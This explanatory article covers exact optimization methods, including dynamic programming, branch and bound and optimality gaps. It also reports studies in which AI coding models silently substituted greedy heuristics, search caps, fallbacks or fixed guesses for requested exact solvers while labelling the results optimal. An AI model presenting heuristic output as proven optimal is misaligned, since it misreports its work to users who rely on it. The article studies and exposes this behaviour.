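# When AI code answers a request for an exact optimization solver with a greedy heuristic

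## What does an exact solver promise that a heuristic does not?

Mathematical optimization is the search for the best choice among many permitted ones, such as the cheapest set of delivery routes or the staff rota with the least overtime. Someone specifies the decisions to make (the variables), the rules a choice must obey (the constraints) and the quantity to maximize or minimize (the objective), and a program then searches for the answer. Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues (2023), in *From Large Language Models and Optimization to Decision Optimization CoPilot*, count United Nations food deliveries and radiotherapy planning among the field's successes, and observe that most people who face such decisions lack the mathematical knowledge or access to experts needed to use it. Large language models now offer a way around this, because a user can describe the problem in ordinary words and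 the model writes the code.

An exact method, if it runs to completion, returns an optimal solution and establishes that no better one exists. A heuristic uses a rule of thumb to find an answer that is often good, but nothing in the procedure establishes how good. Both produce output in the same form, such as a list of items or a timetable, and both can satisfy every constraint, so a user who asked for an exact method and received a heuristic cannot tell from the answer alone.

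### Three items and a weight limit

*DP Example 3*, a set of lecture notes by Toma at Bowdoin College, uses a knapsack problem small enough to check by hand. The knapsack holds at most 50 units of weight. Item A is worth 60 and weighs 10, item B is worth 100 and weighs 20, and item C is worth 120 and weighs 30. The goal is to maximize the total value, taking each item whole or not at all.

A feasible solution satisfies every constraint, whether or not it is the best one. Only the full set, which weighs 60, breaks the limit, so seven of the eight possible subsets are feasible. The optimum is the best objective value of any feasible solution. Here that is 220, from choosing B and C.

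A greedy heuristic makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. The natural version for a knapsack ranks the items by value per unit of weight, here A (6), B (5), then C (4), and packs them in that order while they fit. It packs A and B, but C does not fit into the remaining 20 units, so the routine returns 160. The packing is legal and the program ends normally, but the value is 60 below the optimum. *0-1 Knapsack Problem*, a set of course slides from the University of Science and Technology of China, attributes the shortfall to the empty space, which lowers the value per unit of total capacity to 3.2 for A and B, against 4.4 for B and C.

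Local search improves a solution by small changes until no small change helps. If it can only add or remove one item at a time, it stops immediately at the greedy packing, worth 160, because adding C breaks the weight limit and removing anything lowers the value. If it can also exchange an item in the bag for one outside it, it swaps A for C and reaches 220, which is the optimum. Both searches stop because no allowed change improves the packing, so stopping does not show that a solution is optimal.

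Greedy rules solve some problems exactly. If the items were sacks of grain that the packer could open, the same ranking would take all of A, all of B and two thirds of C, for a value of 240, which is provably the best possible. *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on heuristics for integer programming, names shortest paths and minimum spanning trees (the cheapest way to connect a set of points) as other problems that greedy algorithms solve exactly. A greedy rule guarantees the best answer only when someone has proved it correct for the problem at hand, and a counterexample with three objects shows that this rule fails for the knapsack with whole items.

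### Dynamic programming

The most obvious exact method tries every subset of the items. A set of n items has 2ⁿ subsets, which is eight here and about 10³⁰ for a hundred items. Dynamic programming avoids most of that work by solving each smaller version of the problem once and reusing the answers.

Let T(k, w) stand for the largest value obtainable from the first k items when the capacity is w. Item k either stays out, and then the best value is T(k−1, w), or goes in, and then it earns its value v and leaves its weight less room for the earlier items. So

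T(k, w) = max{ T(k−1, w), v(k) + T(k−1, w − weight(k)) }

where the second option exists only if item k fits, and T is zero when there are no items or no capacity. Toma justifies the step by contradiction. Suppose the best packing contains item k. The rest of the bag must then be the best use of the remaining capacity, because any better use, with item k added back, would beat the packing that was supposed to be best.

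All the weights in the example are multiples of ten, so six columns are enough:

| Items available | w = 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| A, B | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 180 | 220 |

The last cell is the larger of 160 (leave C out) and 120 + 100 (put C in and fill the remaining 20 units optimally). The 160 is the greedy answer, which the greedy routine never compares with 220. To recover the items, one traces back from the last cell. The value 220 differs from the 160 above it, so C is in and the remaining capacity is 20. At capacity 20, the value 100 differs from the 60 above it, so B is in, and no room remains for A.

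### Branch and bound

Most problems do not break down into a table, so integer-programming solvers use a different method. Integer programming describes a problem by linear constraints and a linear objective, with some or all variables restricted to whole numbers. When only some are, it is usually called mixed-integer programming, or MIP. The knapsack problem has one variable per item, equal to 1 if the item goes in and 0 if it stays out. The standard algorithm is branch and bound, which underlies the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX, Xpress and SCIP, according to *Introduction and Concepts*.

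The solver first drops the rule that items must stay whole. The best solution to this easier problem, called the relaxation, is A, B and two thirds of C, worth 240. Every legal packing is still legal in the relaxation, so no legal packing can be worth more than 240. The solver therefore has a bound, a proven limit on how good any solution can be, before it has found any packing.

The relaxed answer takes only a fraction of item C, so the solver splits the problem into two cases, one without C and one with it. Every packing falls into one of the two. The solver then relaxes each case and splits again wherever the relaxed answer still takes a fraction of an item. It keeps the incumbent, the best feasible solution found so far. The overall bound at any moment is the highest value that an unsettled case could still reach. A case the solver has not yet examined inherits the limit of the case it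 came from.

| Case | Best packing if items may be cut | Value | Incumbent afterwards | Bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No decisions yet | A, B, ⅔ of C | 240 | none | 240 |
| 2. C out | A, B | 160 | 160 | 240 |
| 3. C in | C, A, ½ of B | 230 | 160 | 230 |
| 4. C in, B out | C, A | 180 | 180 | 230 |
| 5. C in, B in | C, B | 220 | 220 | 220 |

Case 2 needs no further splitting, since its relaxed answer uses whole items and so is the best packing without C. The same holds for cases 4 and 5. After case 5 no cases remain open and the bound falls to 220, equal to the incumbent, which proves that 220 is the optimum. The solver examined five cases where full enumeration would have examined eight, a small saving here. Larger savings come from discarding cases without searching inside them. If the search had taken the "C in" side first and found 220, it could have dropped the "C out"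 side because of its limit of 160 alone, even if that side contained thousands of packings. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming* describes the same logic for minimization, where the bound starts below the incumbent and rises to meet it.

This is a complete search: one that rules out every alternative, by examining it or by proof, before it stops.

Exact solvers use many heuristics. They run greedy and local-search routines to find good solutions early, which lets them discard more cases. *Introduction and Concepts* cites an experiment on CPLEX, IBM's solver, in which switching off the heuristics slowed it by about 28% on average and left it unable to solve some models. The heuristics find packings, while the relaxations limit how good any packing can be. CP-SAT, a free solver from Google, has a setting that runs only its heuristic parts. *Parameters*, a chapter of an online guide to CP-SAT,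 warns that this setting needs a time limit, since those parts "do not know when to stop".

### Reading an optimality gap

Suppose a time limit ends the search after case 2. The solver has a packing worth 160, the same one the greedy routine returned, and a bound of 240, so the optimum must lie between 160 and 240. The optimality gap is the difference between the incumbent's value and the bound. It is usually given as a percentage, though solver makers differ on which number to divide by.

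Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* gives the formula

gap = |ObjBound − ObjVal| / |ObjVal|

where ObjVal is the incumbent's value and ObjBound is the bound. For the knapsack that is 80/160, or 50%. The function that reports the gap in CPLEX, which IBM's *CPXXgetmiprelgap and CPXgetmiprelgap* documents, also divides by the incumbent (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) and so gives 50% too. Xpress, the solver of the company FICO, uses a different yardstick. The stopping rule in FICO's *MIPRELSTOP* compares the difference with the larger of the two numbers, which here is the bound, and 80/240 is 33%. The textbook definition in *Introduction and Concepts* divides by the bound as well.

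Both percentages are correct. The optimum could be worth up to 50% more than the current packing, which means the current packing could be worth up to 33% less than the optimum. The actual shortfall is 60 out of the optimal 220, or 27%. It can be calculated here because the optimum of this three-item problem is known, but a user whose search stopped early would not know the optimum.

The gap overstates the shortfall whenever the bound is loose. Of the 80 units between 160 and 240, 60 are the packing's shortfall from the optimum of 220, and the other 20 come from the relaxation. *Introduction and Concepts* therefore calls the name "optimality gap" slightly misleading and describes the quantity as a worst-case estimate. A solver can still show a gap after it has found the optimum. If the search had reached case 5 before case 4, it would have had 220 against a bound of 230, a gap of 4.5% by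 Gurobi's formula. Gurobi's support staff describe runs in which the solver finds the best solution early, while the gap is still 40%, and spends the remaining time proving it optimal.

In practice, "optimal" also allows a small tolerance. By default, Gurobi stops and reports an optimal result once its gap falls below 0.0001, according to Gurobi's *MIPGap*, and Xpress has the same default. An "optimal" answer may therefore be 0.01% away from the best. If the objective takes only whole-number values and stays below 10,000, the tolerance is less than one unit, so the solver can't miss a better answer. On a budget of a billion, the answer could be 100,000 away from the best. Users can tighten the setting, though Gurobi advises against zero because solvers calculate with finite precision.

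### What each exact approach guarantees, and when

If an integer program has linear constraints and a linear objective, and the solver runs until the optimality gap closes to its tolerance, the answer is the best one for the model as written. Wasserkrug and colleagues point out that if the model is missing a constraint or has the wrong objective, its optimal solution can still be poor for the actual decision.

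In **constraint programming**, the modeller states rules of almost any form, for example that two jobs may not overlap on one machine, over variables that usually take values from finite lists. Google's *Constraint Optimization* describes the approach as finding feasible solutions among a very large set of candidates. To find an optimum, the solver looks for a better solution each time it finds one, and once it proves that none exists, the last solution is optimal. *Parameters* prints a log from a CP-SAT run on a minimization problem in which the solver found a solution of value 14 within about a hundredth of a second. It then raised the lower limit until 13 was the only better value still possible, and had ruled that out by 2.98 seconds. A heuristic might have found a solution of value 14 just as quickly, but nearly all of the solver's running time went into proving that 14 was optimal.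 The guarantee holds only if the search finishes. Choco, another constraint solver, prints either "Search complete" or "Incomplete search" in its statistics.

**Dynamic programming** gives the exact optimum once its table is complete, provided that the recursion considers every choice and the state (here, the items considered and the capacity left) records everything that affects later decisions. If a new rule forbids packing certain pairs of items together, the remaining capacity is no longer enough, because what can go in next also depends on what is already in the bag. Code that keeps the old table after such a change still runs and still looks like dynamic programming, but it no longer guarantees the optimum. The knapsack version also needs whole-number weights, and its work grows with the number of items times the capacity, so a 50-kilogram limit needs 50 columns in kilograms and 50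 million in milligrams. If interrupted, dynamic programming gives less information about the optimum than branch and bound does. For example, a table stopped after the row for A and B proves that 160 is the best those two items can do, but it gives no limit on what C might add.

**Global optimization.** Some objectives are curved functions with many local optima, which are points that beat everything nearby but may be far from the best. Suppose we want to minimize f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x for x between −2 and 2. A routine that starts at x = 2 and always moves downhill settles near x = 1.35, where f is about −2.62. The lowest point is near x = −1.47, where f is about −5.44. Spatial branch and bound splits the range into pieces and computes a lower bound on f for each. Since x⁴ − 4x² equals (x² − 2)² − 4, it is never below −4, so f is at least −4 between 0 and 2, where x is not negative. A trial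 at x = −1.5 gives about −5.44, so the solver can discard the right half, including the local optimum. On the left half, the same argument gives a lower bound of −6, and the solver keeps halving until the bound and the best value found agree to within the tolerance.

Gurobi (2022) lists spatial branching as its method for problems whose quadratic terms create this kind of landscape. The guarantee requires a finite range for the variables that matter and a formula from which the solver can calculate bounds. If the function is a black box, such as a simulation that returns one number per run, no finite number of trials can rule out a narrow, deeper valley between the tested points unless the user can supply more information, such as a limit on how steeply the function changes.

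### When the proof takes too long

According to *Introduction and Concepts*, all known algorithms for general mixed-integer programming have a running time that grows exponentially with problem size in the worst case, which is the legitimate reason for using heuristics. But the worst case and problem size are both poor predictors of how long a particular problem will take. In a talk on Gurobi, Achterberg (2022) showed that the largest model the solver could handle in a test set had nearly 3.4 million yes-or-no variables. Gurobi finished it in 69.8 seconds because simplifications before the search removed every variable. The smallest model it could not finish within 10,000 seconds had 56 variables, and the search examined more than 140 million cases in that time.

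Even in that failed run, the final gap of 0.09% showed that the solution to the 56-variable model was within about a tenth of a percent of the optimum. An exact solver also returns a status that shows whether it proved optimality, only found a feasible solution, or found none. In CP-SAT, the main statuses are OPTIMAL, FEASIBLE and UNKNOWN, and the solver also gives a bound with FEASIBLE and sometimes with UNKNOWN. A greedy routine has no equivalent of the status or the bound unless someone writes extra code to compute a bound. For some problems, mathematicians have proved how far a greedy answer can fall below the optimum, but *Introduction and Concepts* notes that no such guarantee exists for mixed-integer programs in general.

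*Parameters* cautions that on some problems a solver may not find a good bound in reasonable time even though its solution is excellent, and a user who keeps trying to shrink the gap can waste a lot of effort on an answer that was already fine.

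## What counts as substituting a heuristic, and what does it look like in code?

Silent substitution is a fault in which code delivers a different kind of method from the one requested without telling the user. It occurs when the user asked for an optimum or named an exact method, the code can finish normally without establishing an optimum, and the user gets no notice of this. Code is not faulty merely because it contains a heuristic, which may be the best tool for a hard problem.

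Replacing an exact solver with a greedy heuristic counts as substitution however small the error. Even if the heuristic finds the optimum on one dataset, the user still lacks the guarantee of optimality they asked for. The same is true whether the model mistook the greedy rule for an exact method or chose it knowingly.

### Four requests and a docstring

If a user asks for code to build a staff rota and says "use integer programming", they have named an exact method. Giving them a greedy loop without comment is a silent substitution, even if they never wrote the word "best". An integer program that stops at a time limit is not a silent substitution, as long as the code reports the solver status so the user knows the search did not finish.

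A request to "find the minimum cost" doesn't specify a method, so any algorithm guaranteed to find the minimum satisfies it. For minimum spanning trees, a greedy algorithm has that guarantee. Whether code labeled "greedy" substitutes a heuristic therefore depends on the problem.

A user who writes "Find a good schedule" has not asked for an optimum or an exact method, so a heuristic is a fair answer. Someone outside the field may write "good" and mean "the cheapest possible", and a one-line note that better schedules may exist would help that person. But leaving out the note does not make the heuristic a substitution.

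"Make it fast" is harder to interpret. A user who adds it to a request for the minimum cost still wants the minimum, but if it is the only instruction, a heuristic is a reasonable reading. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*. They had three language models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) write solvers for 100 combinatorial problems, either in plain Python or as a model for Google's CP-SAT solver. One version of the prompt asked only for "a correct solver". The other also told the model to use heuristics whenever possible to make the search more efficient, and suggested randomized restarts. The researchers did not intend the request for efficiency to change the problem, and on optimization problems their checker accepted only optimal answers. A model that took "use heuristics" as permission to drop the guarantee of optimality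 was wrong by those rules, though many human programmers would have read the prompt the same way. The cases that arose under the plain prompt are clearer evidence of silent substitution.

Suppose the code is greedy and its docstring, the short description at the top of a Python function, reads "Greedy heuristic; the result may not be optimal". A programmer who reads the code learns about the substitution, but a manager who sees only the finished rota doesn't. A disclosure counts when it reaches the person who relies on the answer, and a comment often doesn't. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to output only code, so the models could disclose a substitution only in a comment. In one DeepSeek-V3.2 program, for a puzzle about placing queens and a knight's path on a chessboard, the fallback for a failed search carries the comment "hope for the best". The function then returns the fallback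 path in the same format as a real answer, without a warning.

### What developers' published rules ask for

Of the documents Anthropic and OpenAI publish on how their models should behave, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closest to addressing this problem. Anthropic wants Claude either to do its best on a task it takes on or to make clear where it is falling short, and counts it as deception to pass off a deliberately weaker answer as the best available. This plainly covers a model that knows it has taken a shortcut and doesn't disclose it, but a model that mistakenly presents a greedy routine as exact has made an error and has not necessarily deceived anyone.

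OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On 29 October it reorganized the document around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This value applies to solver code because calling a greedy loop an optimizer misstates what the model wrote. The new edition also affects the request for "a good schedule", since it requires models to understand what users intend and value beyond the literal instruction, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

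Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec that is close to the solver case. A user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service replies that only bereaved travellers qualify. ChatGPT must admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay, rather than invent a death in the family. By inference, the same conduct in optimization would be to report that the exact solve did not finish and ask whether a heuristic answer is acceptable.

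The fee is an easier case, though, because the user can see whether the airline cancelled it, whereas a greedy schedule looks like a successful result even when it isn't optimal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes the related complaint that too many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult decisions.

These documents describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledged, according to CNA, that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. In its own evaluation, OpenAI put overall compliance with the Spec at 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both figures cover the whole Spec, so they don't measure how often a model discloses that it has written a heuristic.

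### A greedy loop, with and without a table

Ana, Ben and Cal must each take one of three jobs, and each job needs one person. The table gives the hours each person would need for each job, and the goal is to minimize the total hours.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Cal | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The six possible assignments take 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 21 hours in total. The optimal one, at 9 hours, puts Ana on job 2, Ben on job 3 and Cal on job 1. Even with hundreds of people, the problem isn't hard enough to justify a heuristic, because the Hungarian method has solved assignment problems exactly and quickly since the 1950s.

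The plainest substitute is a loop that gives each person in turn the quickest job still free.

```python
def assign(cost):
    """Return the minimum total hours."""
    free, total = {0, 1, 2}, 0
    for row in cost:
        job = min(free, key=lambda j: row[j])
        free.remove(job)
        total += row[job]
    return total                      # 12
```

Ana gets job 1, Ben gets job 2, and Cal has to take job 3 at nine hours. The total is 12 hours, a third more than necessary. The function works as written, and only its docstring is false. Wang and colleagues found similar loops under the plain prompt. In one of their problems, the nodes of a network must be arranged in a ring with linked nodes as close together as possible, and the hand-written searches tended to settle on the first feasible arrangement.

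The same loop can also appear under a more reassuring name.

```python
def assign_dp(cost):
    """Dynamic programming: dp[i] = best total for the first i people."""
    dp, free = [0, 0, 0, 0], {0, 1, 2}
    for i in range(3):
        job = min(free, key=lambda j: cost[i][j])
        free.remove(job)
        dp[i + 1] = dp[i] + cost[i][job]
    return dp[3]                      # 12
```

`assign_dp` fills a table, and its first entries are correct. `dp[2]` is 3, the lowest total hours for Ana and Ben. But that assignment uses jobs 1 and 2, and the function keeps no record of any other. A real dynamic program for this problem stores the best total for every set of jobs already taken. For the first two people, that means 3 hours for jobs 1 and 2, 5 hours for jobs 1 and 3, and 6 hours for jobs 2 and 3. Adding Cal's time for the remaining job gives 12, 14 and 9, and the smallest of these is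 the optimum. The quickest test is whether the code compares different ways of reaching the same point at each step. `assign_dp` only compares jobs for one person.

This sketch is an illustration. The closest documented errors are in Wang and colleagues' list of faults in hand-written searches, which includes wrong starting values in dynamic programs and tie-breaking rules that discard the partial solution leading to the optimum.

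### A real solver with a way out

Code can call an exact solver and still return a greedy answer.

```python
def assign_optimal(cost):
    try:
        from ortools.sat.python import cp_model
        return solve_with_cp_sat(cost)     # 9
    except Exception:
        return assign(cost)                # 12
```

On a machine with OR-Tools, the Google library that contains CP-SAT, the function returns 9. On a server without the library, the import fails, the exception handler catches the error, and the function returns 12 in the same format. A typo inside `solve_with_cp_sat` has the same effect, and then the exact branch never succeeds. A programmer skimming the file sees a solver call and what looks like a sensible precaution.

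Wang and colleagues saw this form while setting up their experiment. When the instructions did not forbid it, the models wrapped the CP-SAT call in an exception handler that passed hard instances to a hand-written Python loop. The researchers then banned the fallback and required a clear error message if OR-Tools was missing. This is a good rule outside experiments too, because a user who sees an error knows that the code has not yet produced an exact answer.

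Limiting the search is a less obvious way to avoid solving the problem exactly. The function below checks complete assignments one after another and would be exact if it checked all six.

```python
from itertools import permutations

def assign_search(cost, max_tries=3):
    best = float("inf")
    for tries, jobs in enumerate(permutations(range(3))):
        if tries == max_tries:
            break
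        best = min(best, sum(cost[i][j] for i, j in enumerate(jobs)))
    return best                       # 12
```

The first three assignments take 12, 14 and 15 hours, so the function returns 12. With a limit of four it would return 9, which is the optimum, but it would not have checked the last two assignments. Limits are often sensible, and an exact solver that hits one still gives a bound on the optimum. The function above gives no bound, and its output doesn't show whether the limit cut the search short.

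Time limits were so common in Wang and colleagues' early runs that the researchers forbade the models to set any and controlled the running time from outside. For hand-written Python the ban covered only time limits, and some programs limited the number of search steps instead. One problem asks for a set of small squares to be fitted into a large one without overlap. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a search that gave up after 200,000 steps, or 90,000 if there were more than 26 squares, and returned a placement with every square in the same corner. Above 34 squares it returned that placement without searching. Unlike a greedy answer, this placement is useless, but any check of the constraints exposes it, whereas the 12-hour assignment passes every such check.

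### Guesses that narrow the search

Here the code states the whole problem correctly, asks the solver to minimize, and then adds one line.

```python
model.minimize(total_hours)
model.add(x["Ana", 1] == 1)      # Ana's quickest job
status = solver.solve(model)     # OPTIMAL, 12 hours
```

The added line fixes Ana on job 1, where the greedy loop put her. Two assignments remain, taking 12 and 14 hours. The solver proves that 12 is better and returns the status OPTIMAL, which is accurate for the problem it received. This form is harder to catch than a greedy loop because the code uses an established solver that searches completely and proves its result, and the mistake is a single constraint.

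An unproven limit can do the same damage as a fixed choice. In a problem about printing designs from shared templates with as few pressings as possible, GPT-5.3-Codex's plain version left the minimizing to the solver. Under the efficiency prompt, it wrote its own search over the number of pressings and capped some quantities at what a comment called a "claimed dominance bound". On some instances the cap excluded the true optimum, and the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 43%. Wang and colleagues also found generated bounds that were correct and did no harm. A reader has to check the argument for a bound, but the code often omits it.

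Forcing the solver to adopt a valid guess is safe when the problem asks only for a solution that satisfies the rules, because any such solution is correct. GPT-5.3-Codex used a rule of thumb to build a closed knight's tour, a route on which a chess knight visits every square once and returns to its start, and made the solver follow it. This raised the share of correct answers from about 7% to 57%.

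The objective itself may also disappear.

```python
# no model.minimize(...)
model.add(total_hours <= 12)     # the greedy total as target
status = solver.solve(model)     # OPTIMAL, 12 or 9 hours
```

The solver now looks for any assignment of 12 hours or less, and two of the six qualify. CP-SAT also returns OPTIMAL when it solves a problem with no objective, so the caller sees the same status as after a real minimization.

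The assumed target can also be too ambitious. The quickest times for the three jobs are 1, 2 and 4 hours, so no assignment can take less than 7. Code that mistakes this limit for the optimum and demands exactly 7 hours finds no solution. GPT-5.3-Codex made that mistake in a problem about covering bus routes with as few driver shifts as possible. Under the efficiency prompt, the model fixed the number of shifts at a lower limit given in the input, described that limit in a comment as the "known optimal cardinality", and removed the objective. Most instances needed more shifts, and correct answers fell from 75% to 8%. The user can see this failure because the code returns no solution, whereas a target that is too loose still produces a schedule.

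### Local search with restarts

To make local search less likely to end at a poor solution, programmers often run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

```python
def global_minimum(cost, restarts=5):
    runs = [improve_by_swaps(random_assignment(), cost)
            for _ in range(restarts)]
    return min(runs)                  # usually 9
```

Suppose `improve_by_swaps` repeatedly swaps two people's jobs, always choosing the swap that saves the most time, until no swap saves any. The greedy assignment takes 12 hours, and the three possible swaps from it lead to 13, 14 and 15 hours, so the search stops there. From any of the other five assignments, it reaches 9 hours. With five random starts, the function misses the 9-hour assignment only if every start is the greedy assignment, which happens about once in 7,800 runs.

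Its name is still wrong. We know the odds here only because we can list all six assignments. On a problem with thousands of jobs, nobody knows what fraction of starting points leads to the optimum, and many runs may agree only because they all got stuck at the same suboptimal solution. Restarts make the heuristic better, but a user who asked for a global optimum should know that they got a heuristic.

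Code for tuning continuous parameters often has the same structure, with a library routine in place of the swaps. For example, the default methods of `minimize`, a function in Python's SciPy library, search locally and set a flag called `success` to true when the search ends normally. On the two-valley curve x⁴ − 4x² + x, `success` can be true whether the run settles in the shallower valley or the deeper one. If the surrounding code prints "global optimum found" whenever `success` is true, the message is unjustified, because the flag shows only how the routine stopped, not whether another point on the curve is lower.

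Wang and colleagues also include restarts and random moves under "silent loss of completeness", a category their scan flagged in about 16% of the Python programs written under the efficiency prompt. In the clearest case, the task was to fill a grid with numbers so that the sums of its lines are all different and consecutive. GPT-5.3-Codex's plain version tried every arrangement for the smallest grids and used random local search for the rest. The efficiency version dropped the exhaustive search and steered most of its moves toward lines with bad sums. Correct answers fell from 83% to 9%. The prompt had suggested restarts, so using them didn't go against the instructions, but the model didn't mention that the code had lost the guarantee that exhaustive search gave for the smallest grids.

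### What the program prints

Even an exact solver on a correct model can leave the user with a false impression, because other code stands between the solver and the user. A common pattern in CP-SAT programs looks like this:

```python
status = solver.solve(model)
if status in (cp_model.OPTIMAL, cp_model.FEASIBLE):
    print("Optimal hours:", solver.objective_value)
```

The condition correctly checks whether there is a solution to read, but the label "Optimal hours" is accurate only when the status is OPTIMAL. If a time limit ends the search while the 12-hour assignment is still the best found, the status is FEASIBLE and the program prints "Optimal hours: 12". Handling the two statuses separately takes a few more lines.

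```python
if status == cp_model.OPTIMAL:
    print("Proved optimal:", solver.objective_value)
elif status == cp_model.FEASIBLE:
    print("Best found:", solver.objective_value,
          "| no answer can be below:", solver.best_objective_bound)
else:
    print("No solution found")
```

Code can also lose track of whether a result was proved optimal without labelling it falsely. A function that ends with `return solver.objective_value` returns only a number, so its caller can't recover the status. Modelling libraries that work with several solvers also translate each solver's status codes into their own. If a library uses one code for both "proved optimal" and "stopped at a limit with a feasible solution", a caller who checks the code still can't tell the two apart without the solver's own status or the bound.

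The stopping tolerance also affects when a solver labels an answer optimal. If generated code loosens Gurobi's default by setting `MIPGap = 0.05` to save time, Gurobi can report an optimal status for an answer that is up to 5% away from the optimum by its own measure. A reader has to see the line that sets the tolerance to know what the status means.

### An exact answer to the wrong problem

A missing constraint can resemble silent substitution, but it calls for a different response. Suppose Ben is not qualified for job 3, and the code leaves that rule out. The solver returns the 9-hour assignment with the status OPTIMAL, but the assignment is unusable because it puts Ben on job 3. With the rule included, the best total is 12 hours, which the greedy loop would have found by luck. The search was exact, but the code described the wrong problem, so a longer run or a better solver won't help.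 The user has to compare the constraints in the code with the rules of the actual decision.

Wang and colleagues examined hundreds of wrong answers from CP-SAT programs written under the plain prompt, and every one they audited came from a mistranslation of this general sort. Often the model had encoded most of a long list of rules and dropped one or two. In other cases it seemed to match the task to a famous problem and use that problem's rules. In the travelling purchaser problem, the goal is to find the cheapest trip that buys everything on a list, and the buyer may skip towns. The programs from both GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 required a tour through every town. The experiment's pipeline returned errors to the model for correction, but when a rule is missing, the solver raises no error and reports OPTIMAL.

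This error is similar to the fixed greedy choice, since requiring a tour of every town and fixing Ana's job both exclude permitted answers. But the tour requirement came from misreading the problem, while Ana's job was a guess meant to shorten the search. The code alone doesn't always show which happened, although a comment such as "known optimal cardinality" nearly settles it. In either case, the user should delete the constraint and solve again.

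### A heuristic that only supplies a starting point

The other lookalike is a greedy routine whose answer goes to an exact search as a suggestion.

```python
model.add_hint(x["Ana", 1], 1)   # try this first
```

This line differs from the earlier one, `model.add(x["Ana", 1] == 1)`, by a few characters. A hint leaves every assignment available, so the solver may start from Ana on job 1 but must still rule out the alternatives before reporting OPTIMAL. Wang and colleagues note that a poor hint can slow the search but cannot change which solutions are allowed. They counted hints and fixed guesses together, and attribute their nearly neutral combined effect on correctness mostly to the hints.

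A starting solution can save a solver a lot of work. With the greedy loop's 12 hours as the incumbent, the solver can take each of Ana's three options in turn and add the fewest hours Ben and Cal could then need, even if that gives them both the same job.

| Ana takes | Ana's hours | Least for Ben | Least for Cal | Limit for this branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Job 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
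| Job 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

No assignment with Ana on job 1 or job 3 can total less than 12, so the search rules out four of the six assignments without computing their totals. It checks the two with Ana on job 2, finds totals of 15 and 9, and has proved that 9 is the optimum. The greedy total of 12 was a third above the optimum, but the search could still use it to rule out those four assignments.

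Language models add such starting points on their own. In *Combinatorial Optimization for All*, Chacón Sartori and Blum (2026) asked several models to improve ten existing programs for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. One of the ten was an exact branch-and-bound program. They report that the models built heuristic starting solutions into exact methods without specialist guidance, and that running times fell significantly. A reviewer who rejected such a program because it contained the word "greedy" or "nearest neighbour" would be rejecting a sound improvement.

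The reviewer does need to confirm that the rewritten program still performs an exact search. Chacón Sartori and Blum sent a program back to the model if it crashed or produced an invalid tour. Neither check would detect a branch-and-bound program that had kept its new starting tour but lost part of its search, because a tour can be valid without being the shortest.

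## Do AI tools write a heuristic even when told to use a complete algorithm?

At least one tool, GitHub Copilot, did this in an informal test published in April 2025. Researchers gave it a packing problem, and it wrote a greedy rule. They then told it to use a complete algorithm, and it wrote another heuristic. Nobody appears to have run a controlled version of that test on current models, although several studies from 2026 come close.

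### The box-packing test

*Evaluating Code Generation of LLMs in Advanced Computer Science Problems* (Catir, Claesson and Tsoupidi, 2025) tests how well AI tools handle university programming assignments. The researchers chose twelve problems, three from introductory courses and nine from second- and third-year courses. They gave each problem to four tools that students could easily use: Copilot, CodePal (a coding tool built mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and two freely available chat models, Llama3-70b and Mistral-Nemo. Each tool wrote each program in Python, Java and C. The researchers ran every program on 1,000 random inputs and checked the output with their own program.

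In one of the problems, a person is moving out and has to pack a list of belongings into boxes that all hold the same weight, using as few boxes as possible. Computer scientists call this bin packing, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. Copilot's Python program worked like this shortened version:

```python
def count_boxes(capacity, weights):
    closed, load = 0, 0
    for w in weights:
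        if load + w > capacity:
            closed, load = closed + 1, w    # close this box, start another
        else:
            load += w
    return closed + (load > 0)
```

The program fills one box at a time and never returns to a box it has closed. Suppose each box holds 10 and the items weigh 6, 6, 4 and 4, in that order.

| Next item | Load if added to the open box | Decision | Load in the open box | Boxes closed |
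|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | add | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 12 | close the box, start another | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | add | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 14 | close the box, start another | 4 | 2 |

The function also counts the box still open at the end, so it returns 3. Two boxes are enough, each with a 6 and a 4, and one is too few because the items weigh 20 in total. If the user lists the same items in the order 6, 4, 6, 4, the function returns 2.

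Copilot's program matched the optimum on 754 of the 1,000 random inputs. This score counts only exact matches, so it doesn't measure how many extra boxes the program used on the other 246. Catir and colleagues found the true minimum by exhaustive search, so an exact program was practical for inputs of this size. The prompt, however, gave Copilot no limit on the number of items.

When Catir and colleagues then explicitly told Copilot to use a complete algorithm, it wrote a heuristic again. When they told it to use constraint programming, it wrote incorrect code. They mention both attempts only in passing, without reporting how often they tried or what was wrong with the constraint program, so the result shows that naming an exact method can fail but not how often it does. The constraint programming failure is less surprising, because Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2024) found that an assisted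 language model solved about 65% of the easier exercises from a constraint programming course and about 35% of the harder ones.

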